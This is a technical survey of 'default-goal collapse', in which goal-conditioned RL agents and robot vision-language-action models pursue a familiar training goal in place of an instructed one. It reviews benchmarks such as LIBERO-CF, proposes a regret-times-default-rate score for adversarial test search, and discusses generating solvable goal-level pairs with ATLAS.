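# Adversarial search for goals and environments that expose default-goal collapse

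## What default-goal collapse is and where it has been seen

Default-goal collapse is a failure of artificial agents that receive their goal as an input. An agent given a goal it could reach instead competently pursues a different goal that was common in its training. For example, a robot arm trained many times to pick up the soup in a certain scene may pick up the soup again when told to pick up the tomato sauce next to it. The term is not standard, but researchers have studied close relatives of the failure as "goal misgeneralization" in reinforcement learning and "counterfactual failure" in robotics.

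### Terms, and a maze agent as an example

A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn observations into actions. A goal-conditioned agent's policy also takes a goal as input, such as a target state, a formal task or a plain-language instruction. One policy can then serve many goals, and its developers usually hope it will also work for goals absent from training.

A hypothetical agent moves through small grid mazes. At the start of each episode, or complete run, it receives a picture of the maze and an instruction such as "go to the red ball". It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the named object before time runs out and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward over an episode, and reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's policy to raise the average return over the training episodes. A level is one fully specified maze, including its walls, its objects and the agent's starting square.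 A test case pairs a level with a goal.

Suppose nine in ten training episodes carry the instruction "go to the red ball", and the rest name other objects, including green balls and blue keys but never a green key. "Go to the green key" is then a held-out goal. A familiar goal also counts as held-out in a level where the agent was never given it during training, which is the more common situation in the robot studies below. The red ball is the likely default goal, the one the agent falls back on. In this example the default goal is common across training as a whole, but for a robot it may be common only in one particular scene.

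This agent could fail in different ways when told to go to the green key in a maze with open paths to both objects. It may bump into walls or circle until time runs out, which is inability. It may instead take a short route to the red ball and stop there, which is default-goal collapse. Both runs earn a return of 0, so they have the same regret, which is the best achievable return in the test case minus the agent's return.

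Some runs are harder to label. If a wall seals off the key, the walk to the ball shows little, since no policy could have reached the key. If the agent goes to a blue key, it has chosen the wrong object, but this is hardly a default because blue keys were rare in training. An open path shows that some policy could reach the key, but not that this agent could. An easy check is to remove the red ball from the maze and repeat the instruction. If the agent now walks to the green key, it already had the skill and the ball drew it away. If it wanders, the earlier trip to the ball may have hidden an inability to find green keys.

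### Goal misgeneralization

Older work mostly concerns agents with a single intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent kept dodging obstacles and running to the end, often straight past the coin. They distinguished this from capability failures, in which an agent no longer does anything sensible. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. These agents received no goal as input, so only the reward specified it.

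Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tightened the definition by requiring that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally counted an agent as capable if a little tuning would produce the intended behaviour much faster than training from scratch. Dorn, Alex and Krueger, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, then used an environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and they suggested that small features of the environment act as unintended instructions. For the maze agent, seeing a red ball would act as an instruction to go to it. More recent studies examine the training method. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training on randomly drawn levels with training on levels selected for regret,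 and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers more than 100 training pipelines, with over 250 unfamiliar test environments for each.

### Robots that take instructions

The most direct evidence for collapse in goal-conditioned agents comes from vision-language-action models, robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Many research groups fine-tune and test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks such as picking up a named grocery item and placing it in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects shifted very slightly. On most of these tasks, a policy can therefore score highly by recognising the scene and doing what the demonstrations did there.

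*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"), a benchmark that keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but assigns a different task that the scene also allows, one that the fine-tuning data rarely or never showed in that scene. Its 50 tasks fall into four suites: CF-Spatial has 15 tasks aimed at objects that used to be part of the background; CF-Object has 10 that name a different object from the usual one; CF-Long has 10 multi-step tasks with new targets; and CF-OOD ("out of distribution") has 15 with objects that fine-tuning never included. Each model ran 50 trials per task.

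Fang and colleagues measured the grounding rate, which is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the target object, and the success rate, which is the share in which the robot completes the task. They scored every trial against both the task in the instruction ("faithful" scores) and the original training task of that scene ("biased" scores). Biased success is close to a direct measure of collapse, because the robot has to complete the training task when the instruction asked for a different one.

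Success rates on LIBERO-CF, in per cent (instructed task / old training task):

| Model | CF-Spatial | CF-Object | CF-Long | CF-OOD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1 / 80.7 | 0.0 / 97.6 | 0.2 / 54.4 | 0.1 / 81.7 | 0.4 / 78.6 |
| pi-0 | 34.4 / 19.1 | 0.0 / 45.0 | 1.1 / 63.1 | 2.7 / 52.9 | 9.6 / 45.0 |
| pi-0.5 | 24.4 / 56.9 | 5.8 / 66.8 | 15.8 / 50.4 | 6.9 / 69.6 | 13.2 / 60.9 |
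| X-VLA | 3.2 / 58.9 | 0.0 / 50.2 | 47.6 / 9.1 | 4.4 / 38.8 | 13.8 / 39.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT, a seven-billion-parameter model, completed the instructed task in 0.4% of trials on average and the old training task in 78.6%. Physical Intelligence's pi-0.5 averaged 13.2% and 60.9%. Grounding rates show the same pattern but are harder to interpret. On CF-Spatial, pi-0 touched the instructed object in 70.9% of trials and the training object in 37.1%. These rates add up to more than 100%, so the gripper must have touched both objects in some trials.

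To test whether the models could have done what the instructions asked, Fang and colleagues removed the training-task object from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same instructions again. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, pi-0 and pi-0.5, success doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%, and grounding rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. For pi-0.5 alone, success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Collapse therefore explains a good part of the original failure, but not all of it, since the models still failed in most trials without that object. Removing any object also makes the scene less cluttered, which may account for some of the gain. A run with a different object removed would show how much.

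*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains why training would produce such a policy in terms of conditional entropy, H(T | x), the uncertainty that remains about the task T after seeing x. In most of LIBERO's training data, H(T | instruction) and H(T | scene) are both close to zero. Either one is enough to identify the task, so a policy can fit the demonstrations without combining them. The exception is the Goal suite, where ten tasks share a single scene. The results of Fang and colleagues fit this account well. When they removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 98.2% of trials on the object suite but in only 10.0% on the Goal suite, about what a policy would score by carrying out the same one of the ten tasks every time.

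The effect also appears on physical robots, though unevenly. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned pi-0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of each alternative. In a scene with three identical cups, training was weighted towards the middle one. The arm went to the middle cup in eight of ten trials when told to take the left cup, and in seven of ten when told to take the right. When told to take the middle cup, it picked it up every time. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, the same procedure produced one wrong pick in twenty trials. Collapse can also affect the order and length of a task. After training on putting an apple and then a banana on a tray, the robot often placed both when the instruction mentioned only the apple.

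### Does the instruction reach the policy?

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions and found that its success on the object suite was largely unchanged. When they changed the target, such as from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the models still tended to carry out the original action. They concluded that the models tend to ignore language completely.

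Later results make that conclusion look too strong. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, held LIBERO's object scenes fixed and asked four newer policies for another object that was visible, within reach and present in the training data. The policies made a committed approach to the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and to the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, the two policies tested went for the original target in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials. Yet the wording did affect behaviour, since replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence cut pi-0.5's success on the original object tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. A linear classifier could also recover the requested target from the policies' internal activations, so the information was present but had little influence on the choice of object.

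*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) gives a similar account of world action models, robot policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change. It describes a weak signal from the instruction competing with a signal tied to the behaviour learned in training. Changing the strength or direction of these signals, without further training, substantially improved instruction following. This supports the interpretation of the object-removal test that some of the seemingly missing skill was already there.

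Chen and colleagues changed the goal or the layout in 381 trials of pi-0.5 and labelled each result by hand. The arm repeated the original task in 52% of trials and carried out some other training task in 15%. It did what the changed test required, or nearly so, in 27%, and it failed without any coherent movement in only 4%. They use the word "collapse" for that last group, which is the opposite of its meaning here. When they altered several parts of the request at once in the Goal suite, the arm carried out a different trained task in 21 of 30 trials. This is hard to explain if the policy ignores language. It also complicates the idea of a default goal, because the wording of an unfamiliar request can determine which trained goal the policy falls back on.

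### Failures that resemble collapse

In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues changed objects, positions, instructions and surroundings, and reported that models with over 90% success on standard LIBERO fell to 0.0%. In separate demonstrations, the arm moved almost as before when they swapped the target for an unrelated item, removed it, or replaced the instruction with nonsense. Chen and colleagues later found that the released evaluation code gave policies the original instruction in both the reworded-instruction and changed-task tests, while the success check scored the new version. A policy that followed its instruction perfectly would therefore have failed the changed tasks.

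When given the right instruction, pi-0.5 succeeded in 11.0% to 53.0% of changed-task trials, depending on the suite, against 91.8% to 98.6% on the unchanged tasks. The weakness is real but less severe than the first figures suggested. Chen and colleagues also wrote a script that reads the instruction and has the exact object positions. It succeeded in 90 of 100 trials on the object suite, where pi-0.5 succeeded in 11.0%, which confirms that the tasks were feasible. A robot that reaches for an absent bottle, as in the removed-target demonstration, has not collapsed in the sense used here, because no policy could have achieved the goal it was given.

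Replay of a learned movement is a related but distinct failure. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, made familiar containers heavier and signalled the change through the instruction or the image. The success rate of all six policies fell, and most of them changed their lifting commands no more than the commands normally vary between runs. The goal stayed the same throughout, so this is replay without collapse. Collapse can also happen without replay. Chen and colleagues put a wrong object where the target usually stood and then shifted that object by 10 cm. In all nine trials the arm followed the shifted object and picked it up. It chose the wrong object but adjusted its movement to what the camera showed, which distinguishes collapse from blindly repeating coordinates.

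Many failures also come from ordinary misunderstanding. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) reports how OpenVLA-OFT and pi-0.5 failed on 90 tasks outside their training set. In about half of the failed instructions, the model interpreted a spatial phrase from the camera's point of view instead of the table's. In about a quarter, it picked the wrong object. Perhaps only some of those wrong picks involve a default goal, so a low score on unfamiliar instructions does not by itself measure collapse.

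### Why a fixed test set can miss it

A maze agent that always walks to the red ball scores perfectly on a test that only asks it to "go to the red ball". Three of the four standard LIBERO suites, all but Goal, have much the same defect because the scene alone usually reveals the task. Any test with one goal per scene carries this risk, since that goal may be the agent's default. *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving systems that take passenger requests, addresses this by running each traffic situation twice with opposed instructions, such as turning left and continuing straight, so a car that behaves the same way both times should not pass both.

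Test authors who use paired instructions must still guess which scenes and goals will make the agent fail, and the LIBERO-CF figures suggest that such guesses are unreliable. On CF-Long, X-VLA completed the instructed task in 47.6% of trials and the old one in 9.1%. On CF-Object, it never completed the instructed task and completed the old one in half of the trials. An author who wrote only long tasks would have reported that X-VLA rarely falls back on the old task. Authors also tend to check for the default they have in mind. One who checked only for the original task would count the trials in which pi-0.5 carried out some other training task as ordinary failures.

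The number of possible cases can also make collapse hard to find. Jiang and colleagues used ten simulated scenes with six objects in each, which makes 60 combinations, few enough to run them all. A maze with 100 open squares and fixed walls allows 970,200 ways to place the agent, a green key and a red ball on separate squares. If collapse happens only when the ball is near the agent's starting square and the key is around a corner, fifty mazes drawn by hand might contain one such level or none. Better training probably makes failures harder to find. If a few levels that separate the two goals are enough to remove most failures, as the 2% of levels with randomly placed coins were in CoinRun, the remaining failures will be rarer and harder to guess.

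An adversarial search program can propose a goal and a layout, run the agent, score the result and use the score to choose what to try next, so that more of its runs test cases where the agent goes wrong. The robot benchmarks described here use lists of tasks fixed in advance. Even LIBERO-Plus, whose 10,030 tasks came from an automated generator, is a fixed list. Researchers have tried the separate parts of such a search on other agents and other kinds of failure, but no published study appears to have run the whole procedure with default-goal collapse as the score.

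## Scoring a test so that it rewards collapse and not mere difficulty

A search program keeps the highest-scoring test cases and builds new ones from them, so if the score goes up whenever the agent fails, the results soon fill with test cases that no policy could pass. Researchers ran into this problem when they began training agents on levels that a second program designs, a method they call unsupervised environment design. Their main solution, regret, supplies half of a score for default-goal collapse, and the other half has to measure where the agent ends up.

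### Four candidate scores

Suppose the agent attempts one test case many times. In the maze example each run earns 1 or 0, so the average return equals a success rate, and three numbers describe the outcome:

- s is the agent's success rate, the share of runs in which it reaches the instructed goal in time.
- b is the best achievable success rate, which the best possible policy would have on the same test case.
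- d is the default-goal rate, the share of runs that end at the default goal instead of the instructed one.

The simplest score is the failure rate, 1 − s, but it gives every impossible test case the maximum score of 1. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) showed that rewarding a designer for the agent's low return encourages it to make mazes with unreachable goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured this effect in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. Under most training conditions, about 80% of the levels stored by return-minimising designers were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of levels from the usual random generator. Those mice were still learning. The bias towards impossible levels is probably stronger against a fully trained, competent agent, because it fails few solvable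 levels.

Regret is b − s, the shortfall from the best achievable result. In general, for an agent π with goal g in level θ,

G(π; g, θ) = max over π′ of V_g(π′; θ) − V_g(π; θ),

where V_g is the expected return when reaching g earns the reward, and π′ ranges over all policies. An impossible test case has zero regret because the best policy also gets nothing. Collapse has high regret, but so does getting lost on a long route, so regret also favours test cases that are merely hard for this agent.

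In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that regret also cannot be used to distinguish harmful behaviour from merely suboptimal behaviour. They propose comparing the agent's results with what would happen if it were not deployed. A robot that freezes and a robot that hands over the wrong medicine have the same regret on the task, but only the second leaves its user worse off. This matters for collapse because a collapsed agent stays competent while doing the wrong thing.

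The default-goal rate, d, measures collapse more directly. Langosco and colleagues used an early version of it when they counted the runs in which their CoinRun agent missed the coin but still reached the end of the level. But as a search score, d can also reward impossible test cases. An agent that always walks to the red ball has d = 1 even when a wall seals off the green key.

Measuring d requires a separate detector for the default object. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a robot that places a named fruit on a plate. When the experimenters named a different fruit in the same scene, the arm still reached for the original one in all ten episodes. Their progress measure changed only when the gripper grasped the named fruit, so it could not distinguish choosing the wrong fruit from failing to grasp the right one. A run should also count toward d only if it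 ends at the default goal *instead of* the instructed one. In the cheese maze, the researchers credited the mouse with the default goal the first time it stepped into the top-left corner, so a mouse that visits the corner and then finds the cheese scores on both goals, although it has not collapsed.

The combined score multiplies regret by the default-goal rate:

(b − s) × d.

The score, regret multiplied by the fraction d of runs that end at the default goal, is high only if a better result was possible and the agent tended to end at the default goal. This product is an adaptation, and no published study appears to have used it for search. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* comes closest. It measures return on both the default goal and the true goal, but only to diagnose agents after training. The benchmark of Fang and colleagues measures the same two kinds of rate on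 a fixed list of tasks. If the best achievable success rate b is 1 and every failed run ends at the default goal, then regret equals d and the score is d², so an agent that collapses in half its runs scores only a quarter as much as one that always collapses. Taking the square root makes the score equal to d in this case and does not change the ranking.

### Four tests for the maze agent

Suppose the hypothetical maze agent is told to "go to the green key" in four levels, each of which also contains a red ball. Its moves sometimes slip, so even the best policy occasionally runs out of time. In level A, a wall seals off the key. In level B, the route to the key is long and winding, and the ball is far away. In level C, the key is easy to reach, but the ball is in plain view. Level D is easy in every respect.

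| Test | Best achievable success (b) | Agent's success (s) | Ends at red ball (d) | Failure rate (1 − s) | Regret (b − s) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: walled-off key | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B: long route | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.035 |
| C: collapse | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| D: easy | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The walled-off key ranks first on both failure rate and default-goal rate. The collapse test ranks first on regret, but only just ahead of the long route. A slightly longer corridor could reverse that order, and since a maze generator can easily make long corridors, a search on regret might return hundreds of them for each real collapse. On the combined score, the collapse test scores about twenty times higher than the long route.

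*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) recommends another popular score, learnability, or s(1 − s), for training because levels that the agent sometimes solves teach it the most. Learnability is a poor choice for finding collapse because it gives 0.16 to the long route but only 0.09 to the collapse test, and it would give 0 to a test on which the agent collapsed in every run.

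The combined score can still be misleading. For example, a fifth level with a long route to the key and the red ball close to the start might have a b of 0.90, an s of 0.05 and a d of 0.80. It would score 0.68, almost as much as the collapse test. If the agent still reaches the key in only 10% of runs after the ball is removed, it mostly lacks the skill to follow the route and just happened to end up at the ball. The score doesn't reflect this because b is based on the best possible policy, not the agent's own ability. Changing how the searcher estimates b can fix part of the problem.

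### Estimating the best achievable result

The agent's own runs give s and d directly. The best achievable result is harder, because the best policy is usually unknown.

In small, fully known environments, a program can compute the best possible return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this for the cheese maze by finding the shortest path with a standard graph algorithm. The reward is multiplied by 0.999 at each step, so a path of n steps is worth at most 0.999^(n−1). A mouse that takes 100 steps where 20 would do has a regret of about 0.08 even though it succeeds, so a small regret may mean only that the mouse was slow. In a related maze, reaching a dish ends the episode, so the solver treats the dish as an obstacle. It would have to treat the red ball the same way if touching it ended the run.

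Exact solutions take more computation as tasks grow. In a third maze, keys open chests, and each level has either three keys and ten chests or ten keys and three chests. The solver has to consider which three of the ten plentiful objects to collect and in what order (720 ways), the order of the three scarce ones (6 ways), and how to interleave keys and chests so that each key comes before the chest it opens (5 ways). That makes 21,600 sequences per level, which a computer can check quickly. For robot arms, the nearest equivalent is a scripted controller like the one Chen and colleagues wrote.

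A solver that sees the whole map can also set too high a standard. Suppose the agent sees only the squares around it, and the key is equally likely to be at the left or right end of a corridor. The solver always turns the correct way, but any policy with the agent's limited view sometimes turns the wrong way, which leaves some regret that no training could remove. A search would then collect levels that depend on guessing, unless it measures regret against a policy with the same observations as the agent.

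Researchers usually substitute other policies for a solver. Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent alongside the first and estimated regret as the second agent's best return over several runs minus the first agent's average return. If any reference policy beats the agent, the agent's regret is at least the difference between their returns. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* that the reference need not be strong.

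Taking the best of several runs can inflate the estimate, though. If the reference and the agent both reach the key in 20% of runs, at least one of ten reference runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, so the estimated regret averages 0.69 although the two perform equally well. In a level without chance events, taking the best run is fine, because repeating the moves from a successful run would always work. When moves can slip at random, comparing averages is safer.

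Reference policies have a more serious weakness when the target is collapse, because they may share the agent's default. On the CF-Object suite of Fang and colleagues, neither OpenVLA-OFT nor pi-0 ever completed the instructed task, and pi-0.5 did so in only 5.8% of trials. With pi-0 and pi-0.5 as references, OpenVLA-OFT's regret would be only about six percentage points, even though the suite was built from feasible tasks. A reference needs different training data, or training on the tested goal, to expose a default shared by a whole family of policies.

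The regret estimate that takes the least compute uses the best return the agent has ever earned in the level. One version subtracts the agent's current average return, and another, MaxMC, subtracts the agent's prediction of its return. Both need at least one success. An agent that collapses in every run has none, so its estimated regret is zero and the search drops the clearest cases of collapse along with the impossible levels.

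In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid waiting for a lucky run by using the agent's value function, its learned prediction of the return still to come. If the prediction rises during a run and then falls, the peak suggests a result the agent could have reached. In mazes with a key and a locked door, a standard training method that replays high-scoring levels did extremely poorly with the older estimates and much better with this one. But an overconfident value function gives high scores to unsolvable levels, so they set the score to zero wherever the agent has never succeeded. A collapse search using this score would therefore again miss failures on those levels. Their results also measure how well the estimates choose training levels, not how well they find failures in a finished agent.

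Estimates of this kind can even move in the opposite direction from regret. On solvable levels of similar difficulty, regret should fall as the agent's success rate rises. *No Regrets* (2024) found that MaxMC instead rose slightly with success, in a test on 2,500 levels spread evenly over ten bands of success rate. In the keys-and-chests maze, poor estimates from past returns made a regret-based method perform worse than training on random levels.

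Another reference for measuring collapse is the same agent's performance in the same level without the default object. The object-removal test of Fang and colleagues shows how much the choice of reference matters. The table gives two combined scores computed from their averages for the CF-Spatial suite. The first assumes that a perfect controller would always succeed, and the second uses each model's success without the training-task object as the best achievable result.

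| Model | Success, object present | Success, object removed | Old training task completed | Score against a perfect controller | Score against the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1% | 14.4% | 80.7% | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| pi-0 | 34.4% | 51.1% | 19.1% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| pi-0.5 | 24.4% | 54.4% | 56.9% | 0.43 | 0.17 |

OpenVLA-OFT looks by far the worst when the reference is a perfect controller. It looks less collapsed than pi-0.5 when each agent is compared with its own performance without the distraction, because OpenVLA-OFT could seldom do the instructed tasks even then. A search for lost ability should probably use the agent itself as the reference, though this requires extra runs for each test case. A search for any competent pursuit of the wrong goal would use the perfect controller. These results are averages over a suite, and a real search would compute the score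 for each test case.

### Finding the default goal

Measuring the rate d requires a named default goal. The maze agent's designers know that nine in ten training instructions were "go to the red ball", so they can count how often the agent pursues that goal. With robot data, designers can similarly list which task the demonstrations show in each scene.

Counting how often each goal appeared in training can misidentify the default, because an agent need not default to the last or most common goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* trained maze agents without goal input on one target object, or on two in turn. It then tested them in mazes with pairs drawn from 24 objects (276 pairs) and recorded over 100 runs which object each agent reached first. A single score per object predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the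 first stage of training often survived the second, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final ranking considerably.

For the maze agent, this suggests that the default may be "anything round" and that a goal from early in training may outlast a more common one. Experimenters can apply the pairs test to goal-conditioned agents by leaving the instruction blank, though nobody appears to have tried this. The test needs 27,600 short runs per agent, which take little compute in a maze but are infeasible on a physical robot.

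Blank instructions have revealed default goals in simulated robots. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six trained robot models. With an empty instruction, five of them completed one of the scene's tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The task each model completed most often was the same whether the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". Three models most often put the bowl on the plate. One version of GR00T most often put the bowl on top of the cabinet, while another usually put the wine bottle on the rack or turned on the stove. Since these two versions differed, a searcher should not assume that similar agents share a default. The sixth model, SmolVLA, moved its arm in every episode but completed a task in only 2.5%, so blank instructions reveal almost nothing about its default.

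With the instruction removed, pi-0 completed 26.8% of LIBERO's standard object tasks. On CF-Object, where the instruction named a different object, it completed the old training task in 45.0% of trials. The suites differ somewhat, but naming a different object seems to trigger pi-0's default more often than giving no instruction. Blank runs are therefore useful for identifying a default, but they are a poor way to estimate how often the agent falls back on it.

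Training a second policy that never sees the goal may isolate the default more cleanly. Its behaviour in a level estimates what the level alone would lead an agent to do. *LangForce* (2026) reports that such a goal-blind robot policy succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 household tasks, against 47.8% for one that received the instructions. Fang and colleagues corrected pi-0.5 by pushing its actions away from those of a goal-blind policy. This cut completion of the old training tasks from 60.9% to 36.2%, compared with 43.5% when they used pi-0.5's own behaviour under a blank instruction instead. The gap suggests that the separately trained policy captures the default better. Training it takes hours and requires the original training data, which an outside tester may not have.

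*Breaking the Average* (2026) instead defines the default as the action a model produces most often when sampled repeatedly. This catches habits of movement, such as a straight-line approach that ignores an obstacle. Such a habit is not a goal, so to find a default goal, the tester would sample whole runs and take the most common end point.

### Searching without a named default

If the default is named beforehand, the search misses every collapse towards a goal that nobody thought of. Suppose a few of the maze agent's training levels contained a yellow door, and the instruction in those levels was always "go to the yellow door". In a new level with a yellow door and a green key, the agent is told to fetch the key and goes to the door in 90% of runs and to the key in 5%. The best policy would reach the key in 95% of runs, so the regret is 0.90, higher than for any test in the table of mazes.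 But if the red ball is the named default, d is 0 and so is the combined score. Robots can also collapse towards an unexpected goal. In trials by Chen and colleagues, pi-0.5 sometimes carried out a trained task other than the scene's usual one.

The tester can search for high-regret cases first and classify the failures afterwards. The program records where every run ended, and the tester then looks for end points that recur among the high-regret cases and checks them against the training data. The yellow door would show up at once as a recurring end point. But long corridors also produce high regret, so the search spends much of its computing time on cases that the tester will throw away.

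A compromise is to replace d with the largest share of runs that end at any single wrong goal. The yellow-door test would then score 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81, without anyone having named the door, and the long route would still score low as long as its failed runs end in scattered places. No published search appears to have used this version either. It also gives high scores to consistent misreadings, such as going to a blue key when told to find a green one, and you can tell only from the training data whether the blue key was ever a default. It misses defaults that have no end point. In the keys-and-chests maze, for example, agents gathered more keys than they could use, and the researchers had to measure this by the average number of keys the mouse was carrying.

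The two approaches also work in sequence. A first search on regret finds the agent's actual defaults, and a second search with the combined score looks for more cases of each. The first search needs a reference from outside the agent, such as a solver, because using the agent's own best return as the reference would miss any default that the agent never escapes.

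## Generating goals that can be reached in the layouts they are paired with

Multiplying regret by the default-goal rate gives every impossible test case a score of zero, but the search still has to build and check each one before discarding it. If nearly all proposals are impossible, the search spends nearly all its time on them. A search for default-goal collapse therefore needs a generator that chooses the goal and the level together.

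A generator for the maze agent might put five objects in a room, choosing each at random from three types (ball, key and square) and six colours. Each object then has a 1 in 18 chance of being a green key, so only about 25% of rooms contain one. The other rooms can't be used to test whether an agent told to go to the green key collapses.

The default goal must be in the level too. Only about 5% of those rooms contain both a green key and a red ball. The agent must also be able to reach both objects, because it cannot go to the ball instead of the key if the ball is behind a locked door. The two goals must also lead to different places. Walking to the red ball satisfies the instruction "go to a ball", so an agent that always walks there would pass. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls situations that separate the intended goal from its stand-in "proxy-distinguishing".

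### How ATLAS pairs goals with levels

Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, describe ATLAS, a system that generates goals and levels together to train agents. They call a test case a "problem". The levels come from Minigrid, a simulator of small grid worlds, and have one, two, four or six rooms with up to 20 objects. Doors between rooms may be open, closed or locked, and a locked door opens only with a key of the same colour. The agent sees only a five-by-five patch in front of it.

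ATLAS writes each goal as a reward machine, a small state machine that tracks progress, so checking whether the agent succeeded doesn't require interpreting a sentence. After every move, a separate function lists the facts that hold in the agent's view, such as "in front of a ball" or "a key is next to a square". A machine in state u that receives the list L moves to state δ(u, L), where δ is its transition function. For example, the machine for "go to a ball, then go to a red square" has three states. It moves from the first to the second when the list includes "in front of a ball", then to the final state when the list includes "in front of a red square", which earns the agent a reward of 1. The policy receives an encoding of the machine and its current state as its goal input.

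The simplest way to make a pair is independent sampling, which draws the level and the goal separately. The goals use 889 possible facts, most of which are hard to satisfy by luck. Counting the combinations gives 49 facts about facing an object, 21 about carrying one, and 819 that require two particular objects side by side. In a room containing only a blue ball, just four of the 889 can come true: facing a ball, facing a blue ball, carrying a ball and carrying a blue ball. Two objects of different types and colours allow twelve. Averaged over these two cases, about 0.9% of one-step goals are reachable, which is the figure Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured for rooms with one or two objects.

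Level-conditioned sampling draws the level first and then builds the goal only from facts about objects in that level. The difference is large:

| Level | Steps in the goal | Solvable, independent sampling | Solvable, level-conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room, 1–2 objects | 1 | 0.9% | 100% |
| One room, 1–2 objects | 5 | 0.0% | 100% |
| Six rooms, 17–20 objects | 1 | 30.9% | 85.8% |
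| Six rooms, 17–20 objects | 5 | 0.6% | 75.1% |
| Mix used in the main experiments | 1–5 | 2.7% | 83.4% |

When 2.7% of pairs are solvable, a generator proposes about 37 pairs for each one that an agent could solve. Longer goals are less likely to be solvable because every step must be possible. Level-conditioned sampling still produces unsolvable pairs in larger levels, usually because a key that the agent needs is behind a locked door. ATLAS also includes a task-conditioned sampler, which draws the goal first and makes sure that the level contains the objects the goal requires. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues chose the level-conditioned sampler for their experiments because, in practice, the surroundings limit which goals make sense.

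They measured these percentages with a program that walks through the steps of each goal. For every step, it checks whether the agent can reach a suitable object without unlocking anything. If not, it unlocks a door whose colour matches a key within reach and tries again. The program tracks the different orders in which the agent could open doors, because unlocking the only locked green door makes the goal "go to a locked green door" impossible. The check ignores distance, so a pair can pass even if no agent could finish it within the limit of 512 moves. A tester would need to add a shortest-path calculation to catch such pairs.

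ATLAS also makes new pairs by editing old ones, an approach adapted from ACCEL, a training method that edits high-regret levels. ATLAS can edit the level by adding or removing rooms, moving the agent, or moving, replacing, adding or removing objects. It can also edit the goal by replacing a fact or by adding or removing a step. Two further edits use the agent's partial progress. For example, if the goal is to go to a ball and then a red square, and the agent reaches only the ball, one edit makes "go to a ball" the whole goal. The other creates a new level that starts where the agent stopped, with reaching the square as the only goal. ATLAS applies 7 to 10 edits in a row to make each new pair. With only one edit per pair, performance fell by about 40%, and switching off either the level edits or the goal edits also reduced it significantly.

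In the main experiments, ATLAS agents trained on stored pairs with high estimated regret. A comparison agent trained on independently sampled pairs solved almost none of 10,000 solvable test problems. The ATLAS agents did far better, and the solvable share of their stored pairs rose towards 100%, although only 2.7% of the proposed pairs were solvable. The regret estimate requires at least one success, so it removes impossible pairs without an explicit check.

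Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then repeated the experiment with level-conditioned sampling. The randomly trained agent caught up with the others, succeeding on about 91.6% of 150 hand-designed problems, while the regret-based agents gained only one to three percentage points. So most of the advantage of the regret-based methods came from avoiding impossible pairs, and a simple rule about which objects a goal may mention provided nearly the same benefit. This result held for goals with a single sequence of steps, but when goals could branch into alternative routes, success on the hand-designed problems fell by about 35%.

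### From training problems to tests of a frozen agent

ATLAS generates problems to train an agent, whereas a tester works with an agent whose policy is frozen. The regret filter in ATLAS would discard the goal-layout pairs on which that agent always collapses, so the tester has to filter pairs with the solvability program instead, before running the agent. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used their program to compare the samplers and build test sets, but not to select training problems.

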